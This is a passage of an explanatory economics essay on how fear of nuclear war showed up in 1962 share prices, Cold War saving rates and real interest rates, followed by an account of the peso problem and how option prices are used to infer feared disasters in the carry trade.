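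| Texas (15 companies) | −1.88 | yes |
| Eight states with heavily targeted bases (10 companies) | −0.01 | no |

The effect on larger companies suggests that investors relied on what they already knew. Anyone could have found a small company's address in its annual report, but few investors seem to have checked before selling.

We can't turn the gap into a probability of war without knowing how much more of their value investors expected city companies to lose in a nuclear war than other companies. If investors were indifferent to risk and expected an extra loss of 20 per cent, a gap of 0.73 points means the chance of war rose by about 3.7 percentage points. If they expected an extra loss of 50 per cent, it rose by only about 1.5 points.

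### How the gap closed

The gap narrowed sharply on 24 October on news of Khrushchev's letter. Without the controls for industry and common risk factors, it then widened until 8 November. It narrowed again on 9 November, the first trading day after the Defense Department published photographs of the Soviet Union removing its missiles, and had reversed by the time Kennedy ended the blockade. With the controls, it mostly closed over the same period but later reopened.

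The recovery was clearest among larger companies. Among smaller companies, the gap grew to more than 1 point and did not close. Finer suggests that investors were only then learning where these companies were located, though the smaller companies in cities may have been falling behind before the address.

It is hard to explain why the gap between city companies and others widened after Khrushchev gave way on 28 October, since the gap between arms-related and consumer industries had almost disappeared by the next day. Investors who still avoided city companies must have thought a nuclear attack remained possible even though they no longer expected a war economy. They had some reason to think so, because the two governments were still negotiating over inspections and Soviet bombers in Cuba. But the immediate reaction on 23 October is better evidence than the price movements of the following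 weeks.

### Placebo tests and military targets

A gap of 0.73 points could be due to chance, so Finer ran two placebo tests. First, he randomly shuffled the companies between "city" and "elsewhere" 1,000 times, and the largest gap was 0.70 points. Second, he measured the gap between the real groups on 1,000 trading days between October 1960 and October 1964, and it was largest on 23 October 1962.

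The fall in the whole market does not seem enough to explain the gap. City companies tended to do worse whenever the market fell, but it fell more than twice as far on 28 May 1962, when the gap was smaller. Finer also used a different method, which uses other companies' same-day returns and the pattern of the previous eighteen months to predict how city companies would normally have moved. It put the gap at about 0.7 points.

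The results near military targets are much weaker. War planners expected heavy strikes on bases and missile sites in states such as Nebraska and Colorado, but companies there did no worse than others. With only ten companies in eight states, this could easily be chance. Investors may also have underestimated the danger from fallout, which is particularly heavy when a bomb explodes at ground level to destroy a missile site. Share prices of companies in and around Washington barely reacted either, but the sample included only two companies headquartered there.

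Finer takes the losses in Florida and Texas as further evidence that investors feared destruction, because both states are relatively close to Cuba. But the Soviet Union could also attack American cities with bombers, submarines and long-range missiles, so closeness to Cuba accounted for only part of the danger. Investors may have been more worried about a conventional war in the Caribbean. People near Cuba may also have been unusually frightened and sold their shares in local companies. Similar selling by New Yorkers could explain the gap in New York, even if nobody compared the odds for different cities. To test this, we would need to know who sold on 23 October.

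In either case, the gap counts against Ferguson's suggestion that investors found nuclear war impossible to calculate or pointless to prepare for. Swapping shares in a New York company for shares in a small-town company makes sense only if somebody will still recognise the owner's rights after an attack. The stock exchange was also in New York, the most obvious target, so this protection was far from certain.

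### What Americans expected from a nuclear war

Americans' expectations of a world war changed quickly during the Cold War. In Gallup polls collected by Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, the share who thought one likely within five years fell from 76 per cent in March 1951 to 19 per cent in August 1959. It rose to 53 per cent in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and was down to 24 per cent by April 1963.

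No national pollster asked the question during the week of the missile crisis. The closest evidence comes from the National Opinion Research Center, which interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November. About 65 per cent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week, up from 27 per cent in the spring. But 45 per cent believed the Cuban situation had made war less likely, while 28 per cent believed it had made war more likely. Nearly all the interview days came after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, so these answers may mostly reflect relief.

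Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed surveys since 1946 and found that between 63 and 79 per cent of Americans expected a major war to be nuclear. In a Gallup poll a few months after the crisis, 52 per cent rated their own chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war as poor, 37 per cent as 50-50 and 5 per cent as very good (Lyons, *Facing Fear in America*).

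Yet most Americans thought the country would recover. In a December 1963 survey that Finer used, respondents chose between statements about nuclear war ranging from "people would make the best of it" to "the end of all life". A majority, both overall and in the groups most likely to own shares, chose one in which the United States survived or could rebuild. Many of them did not expect to live through the war themselves.

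### From opinion polls to a share price

Finer then built a model to test whether shares had fallen as far as these beliefs implied. In the model, relations between the superpowers are calm, tense or in crisis, and nuclear war can break out only during a crisis.

He estimated the chance of war in three steps:

1. He used the answers of college graduates, who were more likely to own shares. Gallup had asked about world war, so he multiplied the share who thought one likely by 65 per cent, the proportion who expected it to become nuclear. About 9 per cent then thought nuclear war likely within five years in calm periods, and 19 per cent in tense ones.
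2. To turn these shares into probabilities, he assumed that "likely" meant at least a 50 per cent chance, that a third of people put the chance at zero, and that other people's estimates followed a hump-shaped curve. The person in the middle then put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 15 per cent in calm periods and 25 per cent in tense ones.
3. Between July 1953 and July 1965, seven crises involved at least a subtle nuclear threat. They lasted 0.30 years on average. To match the five-year probabilities, nuclear war had to break out at a rate of 0.30 a year during a crisis, which gives each crisis about a 9 per cent chance (0.30 × 0.30) of ending in one.

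Someone who believed this in 1953 would have given the country about a 52 per cent chance of getting through seven such crises without a nuclear war.

If a nuclear war halves consumption and dividends, a 9 per cent chance of war means an expected loss of 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 per cent. Finer considered a halving the best case, because a 1958 war game had predicted that output per worker might return to half its earlier level within a year. The broad share index he used fell only 2.63 per cent.

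The two figures are not directly comparable, because share prices should already have reflected some of the danger before the crisis. Investors in a tense period expect a crisis before long, and the model also assumes that a war would use up the arsenals and be followed by calmer years. Both reduce the effect of a new crisis on share prices. In the model, shares lose about 4.6 per cent when calm gives way to tension, which is more than they lose when the crisis begins. An event study of October 1962 would not measure this earlier fall.

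Some separate evidence suggests that investors mark shares down when war is in the news. *War Discourse and Disaster Premia* analysed seven million *New York Times* articles spanning 160 years and found that shares tended to earn higher returns after the newspaper had written more about war. The effect is small, but we would expect it if investors were demanding extra return for the danger.

### Why the model needs unusually low risk aversion

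Risk aversion, by contrast, makes the predicted fall larger. If a war leaves survivors with a fraction *B* of their former consumption, an extra dollar becomes B^(−γ) times as valuable to them, where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. When consumption halves, the dollar is worth 4 times as much if γ is 2, and 16 times as much if γ is 4.

If we ignore the investor's own death, Finer's equations imply that a war affects share prices roughly like a loss of

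L = (1 − 1/ψ) × (B^(1−γ) − 1)/(γ − 1)

Here ψ measures how willing people are to move spending between years, and Finer sets it at 2. For a war that halves consumption, a coefficient of 2 gives L = 0.5. Multiplying L by the 9 per cent chance of war gives 4.5 per cent again. The full model, which allows for what is already in the price, predicts a fall of 2.60 per cent, almost exactly what happened. At a coefficient of 4, the formula gives 10.5 per cent before that allowance, which is far too much.

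Worse wars require even lower coefficients:

| Fall in consumption | Plain expected loss (per cent) | Coefficient that fits the market | Value of an extra dollar after the war | Value at a coefficient of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4.5 | 2.00 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 75 per cent | 6.75 | 1.62 | 9 times | 256 times |
| 90 per cent | 8.1 | 1.41 | 26 times | 10,000 times |

Economists who use rare disasters to explain share returns, such as Robert Barro and Xavier Gabaix, usually need risk-aversion coefficients of 3 or more. Finer therefore suggests three explanations: investors underreacted, they minded risk less than economists think, or the polls do not reflect the beliefs of the people who set prices.

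### Did investors underreact?

Finer judges investors by what Americans told pollsters, not by the actual danger of the crisis. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) discusses how failures within the two militaries could have led to an accidental war. During the crisis, a Soviet submarine captain who thought he was under attack ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Investors could not have known about this, so their failure to react to it was not an underreaction in Finer's sense.

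Professional fund managers had a reason to underreact. A manager who protected clients against nuclear war would earn lower returns in every year without one, and might not survive to be rewarded if war came. Private investors were trading less in 1962, so managers may have had more influence on prices than usual. But shares responded within a day, and those of companies in likely target areas fell further. If investors underreacted, they moved prices too little, and we can judge that only by relying on the model's estimate of how far prices should have moved.

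### Did they mind risk less?

The main evidence for high risk aversion is the large equity premium, but that evidence would be weaker if investors feared nuclear war. Finer's figures imply 0.58 crises a year, each with a 9 per cent chance of nuclear war, or about a 5 per cent chance of war every year. If war halved the value of shares, the average loss would be 2.6 per cent a year, and shares would have had to earn that much more in peaceful years to make up for it. If investors expected government debt to keep its value in a war, this extra return would explain a good part of the American premium of about 6 per cent, even if they were indifferent to risk.

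The low coefficients also depend on the value of ψ, which Finer took from Gabaix. If ψ is 1.5 instead of 2 and a war halves consumption, the formula allows a coefficient of about 3, which is within the usual range.

### Did the polls mislead?

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Gallup asked only whether a world war was likely, and the share saying yes swung from 47 per cent in July 1960 to 32 per cent in March 1961 and 53 per cent that September. Finer had to assume what "likely" meant and how opinions were spread.

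People's answers to pollsters may also have had little connection to how they invested. Fiske found that most Americans did not expect to survive a nuclear war but did nothing about the danger. In the Illinois survey, only 11.5 per cent said they had changed their activities because of the Cuban crisis.

Richer people may also have had different expectations. *Impact of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Mast, 1966) used a national survey that asked about six responses to the crisis, such as looking for shelter or discussing what the family would do if war started. Among people earning more than $10,000 a year, 53.5 per cent had done at least one, compared with 37.3 per cent of those earning less than $5,000. The people who acted were more optimistic about avoiding war and about rebuilding if war came. If the same was true of investors, they could have taken the crisis seriously and still expected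 a smaller loss than the average American did.

Every frightened investor who sold shares on 23 October needed a buyer. In the December 1963 survey, a third of college graduates rated the chance of nuclear war within five years at 0 or 1 on a scale of 0 to 10. If such people were ready to buy, prices would have fallen less than the typical graduate's fears implied.

Misleading polls are therefore the most likely explanation, because even a moderate error would be enough. If the investors who set prices put the chance of war at 4.5 per cent per crisis instead of 9, the actual fall in shares would, by a rough calculation, fit a coefficient between 3 and 4, close to the values Barro and Gabaix use. Gallup's yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between these two probabilities.

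## Fear of nuclear war, saving and interest rates, 1945 to 1990

Investors who sold shares in New York companies in October 1962 could hope to spend the money somewhere else after a war. Nobody could spend money after extinction, but fear of it can still affect prices, because people save less when they think they may not live to spend their savings. Lower saving raises real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). Economists can look for this effect in the Cold War, when many Americans feared a nuclear war that they did not expect to survive.

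### The interest-rate rule

Imagine a woman deciding whether to spend a pound now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate of *r*. Three things make next year's money worth less to her:

1. She is impatient, so she counts next year's satisfaction as worth only 1/(1 + ρ) of the same satisfaction today.
2. She expects to be richer. If her consumption grows at a rate *g*, an extra pound next year is worth (1 + g)^(−γ) times as much to her as a pound today. The number γ measures how much she wants to keep her consumption smooth. In simple models it is also her coefficient of risk aversion.
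3. She may not be alive. If δ is the hazard rate of extinction, she has a chance of 1 − δ of being there to spend the money.

She has no reason to lend more or less than she does already when a pound lent is worth exactly as much to her as a pound spent:

1 = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

Solving for the interest rate gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / (1 − δ). When all the rates are small, this is close to a simple sum:

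r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

If impatience is 1 per cent, growth is 2 per cent and γ is 1, the real interest rate is about 3 per cent when the hazard is zero. A 1 per cent hazard raises it to about 4 per cent. Some economists now apply the same rule to AI.

Share prices react much more strongly. A share with a dividend yield of 3 per cent costs about 33 times its yearly dividend. If the hazard is 1 per cent every year from now on, the chance that anybody will be alive to collect the dividend in fifty years is only 61 per cent. Other things equal, investors then require a yield of 4 per cent, so the price falls by a quarter, to 25 times the dividend. A perpetual inflation-proof bond yielding 3 per cent would lose just as much, while a one-year bond would lose only about 1 per cent.

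Under the rule, a higher risk of catastrophe can raise the interest rate or slow the growth of consumption. If the return on new factories keeps the interest rate at 3 per cent, frightened people still spend more now and save less, so their consumption grows more slowly. With γ at 2, a 1 per cent hazard would then lower consumption growth by half a percentage point. Economists therefore looked for fear of nuclear war in saving as well as in interest rates.

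### The Doomsday Clock and American saving

The economist Joel Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, also assumed that a nuclear war would kill both savers and their heirs, which removes the wish to leave heirs money as a reason to save.

To test the idea, Slemrod needed a yearly measure of fear, but pollsters had not asked the same question throughout the period. He used the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they think the danger of nuclear war has grown. It stood at two minutes to midnight for most of the 1950s, and at twelve minutes in the mid-1960s and again in 1973. He compared the Clock with net private saving in the United States from 1948 to 1979, controlling for income, wealth and unemployment.

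Moving the Clock from twelve minutes to two went with a fall in saving of about 1.7 percentage points. This is a large fall, since saving averaged 10.2 per cent of income over the period and usually stayed within about a point of that. Slemrod also multiplied a measure based on the Clock by the number of Soviet missiles and long-range bombers, because a war would have killed more people in 1979 than in 1950. On this measure, moving the Clock from nine minutes to four with the arsenal of 1979 went with an even larger fall of 3.9 points. But the Soviet arsenal grew over the period, so this result could reflect anything else that changed steadily after the war.

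Slemrod used a model in which life has two periods of about thirty years to check whether sensible people would react this strongly. If the chance of nuclear war before the second period rises by 10 percentage points, and people are moderately willing to shift their spending over time, saving falls by 2.0 points. Under his other assumptions, the fall ranges from 0.4 to 6.2 points. The effect he found in the data is therefore plausible, but so are effects a quarter as large or nearly four times as large.

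The statistical evidence is weaker than 32 years of data suggest, because the Clock's setting changed only eight times. Anything else that encouraged saving in the mid-1960s and discouraged it in the 1950s would have fitted the data about as well. Slemrod argued that a more sensitive measure would probably show a larger effect, since the Clock misses short-lived scares.

The Clock also tracked public fear poorly. Its editors moved it from two minutes before midnight to seven in 1960 and left it there throughout 1962, even during the missile crisis. Yet in the Gallup polls that Smith collected, the share of Americans who expected a world war nearly tripled between 1959 and 1961.

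Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added a measure of press coverage of nuclear war and again found less saving when the threat seemed greater. He did not regard the evidence as conclusive. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, combined the Clock with a new series of public opinion surveys, which partly answers the objection. They found that fear of war significantly reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

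The official saving figures were also misleading. Patric Hendershott and Joe Peek (1989), in *Aggregate U.S. Private Saving*, pointed out that the official statistics treated a new car as pure consumption, left out money that people paid into government pensions, and counted all interest as income, although part of it only made up for inflation. With these errors corrected, personal and private saving in 1983–85 was about 5 per cent below its average since 1950, rather than about 20 per cent, so there was much less of a decline for fear to explain. The corrections also reduced the Clock's coefficient in Hendershott and Peek's equation for personal saving from 0.0049 to 0.0013, which means that nearly three quarters of the apparent effect of nuclear fear had come from the way the government measured saving. The smaller estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

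### Comparing countries

Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, avoided the Clock altogether. Gallup's partner institutes had asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. For twenty rich countries, Slemrod compared average private saving in 1981–84 with the share of people who put the chance at 50 per cent or more. Here are some of his figures:

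| Country | People who put the chance of world war at 50 per cent or more (per cent) | Private saving rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.5 | 9.6 |
| Spain | 48.7 | 10.4 |
| Canada | 43.0 | 16.3 |
| Japan | 38.0 | 19.3 |
| United Kingdom | 31.7 | 11.4 |
| Sweden | 30.3 | 9.5 |
| Greece | 18.2 | 18.9 |

Before adjusting for other factors, a 10-point higher share of fearful people was associated with a saving rate 2.5 percentage points lower. The difference grew to 4.1 points after Slemrod controlled for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men worked. The result held when he left out the United States, the most fearful country. However, these estimates gave more weight to countries with larger populations. When he weighted all countries equally, the effect fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

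An effect of 4.1 points is also hard to believe. It implies that Swedes, who were much less afraid than Americans, should have saved about 10 points more of their income, but the two countries saved almost exactly the same share. Other differences, such as Sweden's older population, would have to account for the missing 10 points, and the equation estimates seven numbers from only twenty countries.

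The years that followed in the United States provide a better test. The share of Americans who saw at least a 50 per cent chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52 per cent at the end of 1983 to 29 per cent in 1989. If Slemrod's estimate also applied to changes over time, private saving should have risen by more than 9 points, roughly doubling. Instead, American saving fell sharply, and economists at the end of the decade were trying to explain why.

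Other possible explanations for changes in saving include rising wealth, pensions and taxes. *Why Have Private Saving Rates in the United States and Canada Diverged?* treats the two countries as a natural experiment, because their saving rates moved together for almost 25 years before separating. A nuclear war would have endangered both countries, and a fear they shared can't explain why their saving rates separated. Americans were more afraid than Canadians in the early 1980s, but to show that this difference affected saving, we would need to know whether it emerged at the same time as the difference in saving rates.

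### Asking savers themselves

If fear of war discourages saving, frightened people should save less than calm people in the same country and year. Comparing them removes the effects of inflation, tax policy and anything else that affects the whole country at once. The political scientist Bruce Russett and his colleague Miles Lackey made this comparison in 1985 with data from an American election survey. Slemrod reports that, among Americans who saved anything, they found that those more afraid of war saved less. They found no consistent relationship between fear and national saving in several advanced countries.

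Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, then used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, nobody had previously designed a survey specifically to test the idea. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less relative to their current saving. These differences remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

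This is the best evidence that fear of nuclear war affected saving, but the cause could run the other way, because people who have saved nothing may find it comforting to say that a war would have made saving pointless. The timing also weakens the evidence. The Cold War was ending by 1990, and the people who still expected a nuclear war may have differed from the frightened majority of 1983 in ways that no survey recorded.

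Later research on ordinary death supports the general idea that people save less when they doubt they will survive. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle asked people about their chances of living to various ages. A 28-year-old man typically put his chance of surviving the next five years at 92.8 per cent, when the true figure was 99.4 per cent. He was in effect imagining an extra risk of death of about 1.4 per cent a year, which by the interest-rate rule discourages saving as much as 1.4 percentage points of extra impatience would. Older people overestimated their chances. A 68-year-old with a 71.4 per cent chance of living to 78 put it at 82.4 per cent.

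In the version published in 2019, Heimer and colleagues put these beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving. In the model, young people saved 26 per cent less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and retired people spent their savings 27 per cent more slowly. The survey also showed that people's beliefs about survival were related to how they actually saved. An earlier draft attributed the mistakes to people giving too much weight to the most vivid causes of death. Nuclear war was certainly vivid in the early 1980s. The effect on interest rates is less clear, because slower spending by the old partly offsets lower saving by the young.

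### What fear explained in Treasury bill rates

Hendershott and Peek (1989), in *Treasury Bill Rates in the 1970s and 1980s*, tried to explain why real interest rates had been so high in the early 1980s. A conventional model that fitted the years up to 1979 well underestimated the rate for early 1982 by 5.5 percentage points. They added the Clock and a new measure of monetary policy to the model, and estimated it on six-month government bills from 1959 to 1988.

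After tax and expected inflation, the return on these bills rose from an average of −2.15 per cent in 1979–80 to 2.24 per cent in 1981–84. The model divides the rise of 4.39 points as follows:

| Cause | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lower expected inflation | +2.0 |
| Less saving by oil exporters | +1.6 |
| Fear of nuclear war | +0.4 |
| Government deficits | +0.2 |
| Monetary policy | −0.25 |
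| Business cycle | −0.5 |
| Unexplained | +0.9 |

Fear of nuclear war therefore explains less than a tenth of the rise, and the part the model can't explain is more than twice as large. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true contribution could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 points. By the same estimates, moving the Clock from twelve minutes to two would raise the interest rate by about 0.9 points.

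Even this modest result rests mainly on one episode. The editors moved the Clock sharply towards midnight just as inflation was falling and the oil exporters' surpluses were disappearing, so any variable that changed at the beginning of the 1980s could seem to have had some effect. Hendershott and Peek thought that Ronald Reagan's election and his "evil empire" speeches had probably caused the greater fear. But the Clock had already reached four minutes to midnight in January 1981, the month he took office, and he did not call the Soviet Union an "evil empire" until 1983.

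Fear of war can also lower interest rates by discouraging investment. Slemrod pointed out that a company has less reason to build a factory that a war may destroy, and if it builds less, it borrows less. Hendershott and Peek expected the effect on saving to be stronger, because people saving for retirement look further ahead than companies buying equipment. Unlike the danger of war, the danger of extinction does not by itself give a company a reason to borrow less, because extinction would eliminate its creditors along with its factory, leaving no one to repay.

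### Why nuclear war is an imperfect test of extinction

If savers in the 1960s had believed what Americans told pollsters and acted on it, interest rates would have been much higher. Finer's figures for 1953 to 1965 imply about a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. If savers expected half of them to die in such a war, their yearly risk of dying in one was 2.5 per cent, and the rule adds 2.5 points to the real interest rate. But between 1959 and 1970 the six-month government bill returned only about 1.5 per cent after tax and inflation. Subtracting the 2.5 points leaves −1 per cent for impatience and growth together, which should be positive when people prefer to have things sooner and their incomes are rising.

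One explanation is that the people with most of the savings thought war much less likely than the polls suggest. Another is that many savers expected to survive in a poorer country. Fear of a recoverable disaster makes people want more safe assets and so tends to lower the interest rates on them. During North Korea's missile tests, Carmen and Vincent Reinhart (2017), in *The Fear Factor in Today's Interest Rates*, argued that this was happening with American government debt. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Just What Are the Risks That Alarm Ken Rogoff?*, had also linked low interest rates to fear of tail risks. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* disputed the Reinharts' argument, saying that most real disasters bring inflation, which makes ordinary government bonds a poor refuge.

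Fear of dying in a nuclear war gave savers a reason to save less, which raises interest rates, while fear of surviving it in poverty gave them a reason to save more, which lowers rates. Interest rates could therefore have stayed flat during the Cold War even if savers were very frightened. A danger that would leave no survivors would not have these offsetting effects, because nobody would need savings afterward.

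## The peso problem: risks that are priced but do not happen

If investors allowed for the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War, they can look mistaken simply because the war never came. This is the peso problem, named after the Mexican currency. The Mexican government held the peso at one exchange rate for 22 years, and lenders kept demanding extra interest in case it abandoned that rate.

### The Mexican peso from 1954 to 1976

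In April 1954 the Mexican government devalued the peso from 8.65 to 12.50 to the dollar, and kept that rate until 31 August 1976. The economist Paul Krugman (2010) recalls in *Pesos, Ponzi, And Financial Sector Profits* that Mexican bonds still yielded several percentage points more than American ones. Anyone who borrowed dollars, lent the money in pesos and changed it back at the same rate kept the difference. In an efficient market, competition should have removed such an easy profit.

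Lenders had good reason to be cautious. *Dollarization in Mexico* (Ortiz 1983) gives the earlier fixed rates as 3.60 pesos to the dollar from 1933, 4.85 from 1940 and 8.65 from 1949. Mexico had devalued three times in 21 years, and each time the peso had lost between 26 and 44 per cent of its value in dollars. A lender who expected this pattern to continue would have put the chance of another devaluation at about one in seven each year and the loss at about a third, and would have needed nearly 5 percentage points of extra interest to break even.

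Mexican depositors also feared a devaluation in 1958, when the trade deficit was large and business owners distrusted the incoming president. By the end of that year, customers of private banks held dollars worth more than 46 pesos for every 100 pesos on deposit, but the peso was not devalued until 1976. By the end of 1975 the figure had dropped to about 6, so depositors were much calmer a few months before the devaluation than they had been in 1958.

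When the government let the peso float, the dollar quickly rose to between 20 and 21 pesos. The peso eventually lost about 45.5 per cent of its dollar value. By a rough calculation, an investor who had lent in pesos since 1954 needed about 2.7 percentage points of extra interest a year to cover this loss. The interest gap that had looked like a market error was therefore roughly enough, or somewhat more than enough. Investors who had started lending in the 1970s lost money.

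The price in Chicago shortly before the devaluation is harder to interpret. In June 1976 traders there could agree to exchange pesos for dollars three months later at about 13 to the dollar, only 4 per cent above the official rate. If they were indifferent to risk and expected a rate of 20 after a devaluation, they put the chance of a devaluation within three months at about 7 per cent. They may instead have been nearly certain of a very small devaluation. Ortiz thinks people generally expected a smaller fall than the one that came.

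A trader in Chicago who agreed in June to sell pesos at 13 to the dollar could have bought them at about 20 in September, for a profit of about $35 on every $100 of pesos sold. Savers who held dollars inside Mexico did less well in the next crisis. In August 1982 the authorities stopped them from moving dollar deposits abroad and decreed that banks would repay the deposits in pesos, at 70 to the dollar.

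### Where the idea came from

Economists usually credit the idea to Milton Friedman, but the evidence is thin. Krugman, who was a graduate student at MIT in the mid-1970s, writes that the term came from the students' lunchroom there and that nobody was sure who had invented it. Edwards (2020), in *Milton Friedman and Exchange Rates in Developing Countries*, searched Friedman's archive for his views on poorer countries and lists India, Israel, Yugoslavia, Brazil and Chile as examples, but not Mexico. Friedman could still have raised the idea in conversation. The idea may be older than the name, since *I discovered the peso problem*, a 2013 paper, connects it with Irving Fisher, an American economist who died in 1947.

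The written record is clearer. Kenneth Rogoff wrote an unpublished paper at MIT in 1977 on whether currency traders' expectations were rational. Lewis (1991) credits Rogoff's 1980 work with first pointing out that traders who expect a sudden change of policy will keep making errors in the same direction until the change comes. Also in 1980, William Krasker used the term "peso problem" in the title of an article on testing the efficiency of currency markets. Lewis used the idea to study American interest rates between 1979 and 1982, when investors may have been expecting a change in monetary policy.

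### How a fair price looks wrong

Suppose a currency has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing 40 per cent of its value. The expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 per cent a year, so investors who are indifferent to risk want about 2 percentage points more interest than they could earn on dollars. The exact figure is slightly higher, because a devaluation also reduces the value of the interest. If dollars earn 5 per cent, the fair rate on the other currency is 1.05/0.98 − 1, or 7.14 per cent.

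A researcher now collects ten years of data to find out whether the gap of 2 points was justified. The chance that she sees no devaluation is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. Her possible results are:

| Devaluations in ten years | Chance (per cent) | Apparent yearly gain from lending in the risky currency (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | +2 |
| One | 32 | −2 |
| Two | 7 | −6 |
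| Three or more | 1 | −10 or worse |

Weighted by their chances, the results average zero, as they should when the price is fair. But no single ten-year period can show an average of zero, because that would take exactly half a devaluation. In the most likely case, there is no devaluation and the researcher finds a steady profit of 2 points a year. Because the profit hardly varies, a standard statistical test will strongly reject efficiency. She would need about 76 years of data to estimate the average loss to within 2 points. Mexico's 22 years without a devaluation would not have been remarkable either, since at these odds the chance of such a run was about one in three.

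### What happens to the statistics

Evans, in *Peso Problems*, defines the term more generally. A peso problem arises when the economy might suddenly shift to a different pattern of shocks, and this possibility affects what rational investors expect. The shift can be a devaluation, a change in monetary policy or the outbreak of a war.

The effect on forecasts follows from a short calculation. Let *N* be the average value of the currency if the present policy continues, *D* its average value after a shift, and *p* the chance of the shift. The rational forecast is

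F = (1 − p)N + pD

In every period when the policy survives, the currency turns out to be worth more than this forecast, on average by

N − F = p(N − D)

At 12.50 to the dollar, a peso was worth 8 cents. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a fall to 4.8 cents, the forecast is 7.84 cents, and the peso ends every year 0.16 cents above it until the devaluation. Investors therefore seem to keep making the same mistake.

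The errors can also look predictable. If the chance of devaluation doubles to 10 per cent, the fair interest gap doubles to about 4 points, and so does the profit of anyone who lends in the currency while the exchange rate holds. A researcher would find that high interest rates predict high profits, although the rates were high only because investors were more afraid of a devaluation. Maurice Obstfeld's *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* presents a model in which rational investors make errors that look predictable in this way.

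In Obstfeld's model, forward prices can even point in the wrong direction. For example, a currency might gain 1 per cent in a normal year but have a 5 per cent chance each year of losing 40 per cent. On average it loses about 1 per cent a year, so the forward price is below today's price, even though the currency rises in 19 years out of 20.

Shares can have the same problem. If investors begin to fear that a government will seize an industry, its share prices fall, and they recover if the fear passes. Dividends may not change, so a researcher who compares prices with dividends sees swings that look irrational. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) makes the general point that sound markets can look flawed when prices allow for extreme possibilities.

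### Measuring the feared event with options

In the carry trade, a modern version of lending in pesos, traders borrow in currencies with low interest rates and lend in currencies with high ones. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2011) studied this trade in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, using data on 20 currencies from 1976 to 2009. The trade earned 4.8 per cent a year on average, compared with the 5.8 per cent that American shares earned above treasury bills, and its returns varied only a third as much. Its profits had no clear relationship with share returns, consumption growth or other usual measures of risk.

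The profits may have compensated traders for the risk of a disaster that did not happen in those years. Currency options offer a test, because a trader can buy them to limit her loss. If the profits are compensation for disaster risk, most of them should disappear when she pays for this protection. For six currencies between 1987 and 2009, the carry trade earned 2.96 per cent a year without options and 1.58 per cent with them.

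Burnside and colleagues then used the two versions to estimate how much traders would lose in the feared event. Entering the trade costs nothing up front, so by the usual pricing rule its possible gains and losses must add up to zero once each is multiplied by its probability and its weight *m*. Let *p* be the chance of the event and *m′* its weight. *A* and *B* are the average weighted profits in ordinary months without and with options, and *z* and *h* are the corresponding payoffs in the event. Then:

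(1 − p)A + p m′ z = 0

(1 − p)B + p m′ h = 0

Dividing one equation by the other removes *p* and *m′*, which nobody can observe, and leaves

z = h × A/B

The options limit the loss *h* to what the trader paid for them, about 1.05 per cent in a month. The weighted profit without options was about twice the profit with them, so the loss without options must also be about twice as large. Burnside and colleagues estimated that loss at 2.2 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 3.3 per cent. A second set of option prices gave an estimate of about 4 per cent.

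A loss of 2.2 per cent is far too small to be a currency crash. Traders had suffered worse in ordinary times, including a loss of 8.9 per cent in March 1991 on the wider set of currencies. They would demand so much compensation for the smaller loss only if it came when they desperately needed money. If the event comes once in 700 months on average, a dollar must be worth about 93 times as much during the event as in ordinary months. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, consumption would have to fall by about two thirds to make a dollar that valuable. If the event is that rare, traders had a 68 per cent chance of not seeing it in the 268 months of the study.

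Burnside and colleagues recognised that their method can always find some imaginary event that explains the profits. As a check, they repeated the calculation with American shares and share options. In the event they inferred, shares would lose about 19 per cent and a dollar would be worth about 68 times as much as usual. They argue that their explanation is supported because 68 is close to the 93 they estimated from currencies. This support is weak, because the estimate of 93 is so uncertain that almost any value below 190 would have been compatible with it. The stronger result is the small size of the currency loss, which does not depend on how likely the event is.

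The method also assumes that the options pay out. Options would not protect traders against a catastrophe that closed the Chicago exchange or bankrupted the options' sellers, so the calculation would not measure fear of such an event. It can therefore detect fear of a recoverable disaster but not of extinction.

### What a quiet decade can tell us

When a feared event does not happen, that is weak evidence that the risk was imaginary. A country with no risk of devaluation is certain to go ten years without one, but a country with a 5 per cent risk each year still has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. Ten years without a devaluation therefore favour zero risk over a 5 per cent yearly risk by less than two to one. They are better evidence against a large risk, because a country with a 30 per cent risk each year would have less than a 3 per cent chance of avoiding devaluation for the whole decade.

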